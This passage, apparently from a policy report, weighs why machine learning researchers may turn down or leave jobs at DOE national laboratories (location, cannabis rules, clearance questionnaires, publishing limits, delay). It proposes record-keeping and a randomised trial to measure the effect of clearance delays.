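Location matters to AI researchers too. In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, 63 percent of respondents named it as a main consideration in choosing where to work after their doctorates. Los Alamos is remote and short of housing. Livermore is within reach of Silicon Valley, which makes life easier for researchers' partners but puts the researchers close to AI companies that might hire them away.

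The evidence on drug rules comes from a 2023 survey of people aged 18 to 30 by ClearanceJobs and the Intelligence and National Security Foundation, a non-profit group. According to Marijuana Moment, a news site about cannabis policy, almost 80 percent of respondents said they would or might consider a federal job that required a clearance, and 40 percent had used cannabis in the past year. One in five had decided against applying for a federal job because of the cannabis rules, and one in ten had withdrawn an application.

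Many of these candidates may have been acting on a misunderstanding of the government's cannabis policy for applicants and clearance holders. Only 4 percent understood the policy, according to INSA's *New INSF and ClearanceJobs Paper* (2023), and just 15 percent were unwilling to stop using cannabis. ClearanceJobs' *Uncleared and Confused* reported that the policy would not deter most young people once they knew what it was. A laboratory could therefore recover some of these candidates by explaining the rules early. However, the survey was about drugs, and people who answer questions about a single deterrent may exaggerate its importance. It also covered young adults in general, few of whom would have had an offer from an AI company as an alternative.

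The length of the clearance process makes no difference to candidates who won't give up cannabis, because drug testing continues for as long as they hold a clearance. Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process* warns that Q and L holders, as well as applicants, face random drug tests and tests for cause.

Privacy is a separate objection, and the surveys barely cover it. One in five of the young adults said having to report drug use would keep them from applying. Some presumably feared being turned down, but others may not have wanted to tell the government. No comparable figure exists for the questions about foreign contacts, which could be more troublesome for someone who has spent five years in an international research group. An uncleared job avoids the long questionnaire, but Sandia still reviews the background of every new employee.

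Limits on publishing could plausibly deter candidates, but there is very little evidence that they do. AI researchers gave government a low score for research freedom, but the survey did not ask about publication separately. The score may reflect worries about secrecy, or it may equally reflect a belief that managers would choose their projects.

### How to tell delay from the other causes

These causes would take effect at different points in the hiring process, which gives an analyst something to work with.

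| Reason for leaving | When most losses would occur | Likely effect of a faster clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Long wait | Throughout the wait | Fewer losses |
| Low pay | When the candidate compares offers | Little, unless she is waiting unpaid |
| Location | Before she accepts, or after several years | None |
| Drug rules | Before she applies, or when she sees the form | None |
| Intrusive questions | When she sees the form | None |
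| Limits on publishing | Before she accepts, or once her work is classified | None |

A laboratory could begin by recording the dates of each machine learning candidate's offer, acceptance, first day of work, clearance decision and any withdrawal. It would also need to note whether the candidate had useful unclassified work while waiting. If most withdrawals came in the first two weeks, the clearance form would be a more likely cause than the wait. If they came steadily over five months, delay would look more important, although some would still be about money. Both causes can affect the same decision. A candidate who gets a rival offer in the fourth month may be tempted by the higher pay, and because the clearance is slow, the offer arrives before she has settled into her job.

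Comparing dropout rates for cleared and uncleared posts at the same laboratory would not isolate the effect of clearance delays. Besides the wait, candidates for Q posts face a longer questionnaire, stricter rules on publishing and on reporting foreign travel, and often the prospect of working in a secure building. Any of these could raise the dropout rate.

A better approach would compare candidates for similar posts who waited different lengths of time. Q clearance cases took considerably longer in fiscal 2024 than in 2022, while the drug rules and the distance from Los Alamos to the nearest city stayed the same. But NNSA's contractors raised pay in 2022 and technology companies cut back soon afterwards, so a simple comparison of the two years would confuse the effect of longer waits with the effect of better pay and weaker competition.

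A randomised trial would avoid that problem. The Department of Energy could ask DCSA to expedite the cases of half the new technical hires, chosen at random, and compare how many in each half were still there after their clearances arrived. If 5 percent of hires left each month, about 23 percent would leave during a five-month wait and 14 percent during a three-month one. The trial would need roughly 335 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

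The three laboratories may not hire 670 machine learning researchers even over several years, but a trial could include other scientists and engineers, since the department decided more than 9,000 new Q cases for contractors in 2025. That trial would measure fairly precisely how delay affects technical staff, but the laboratories would still have to ask the machine learning researchers in it whether they had received a better offer while waiting.
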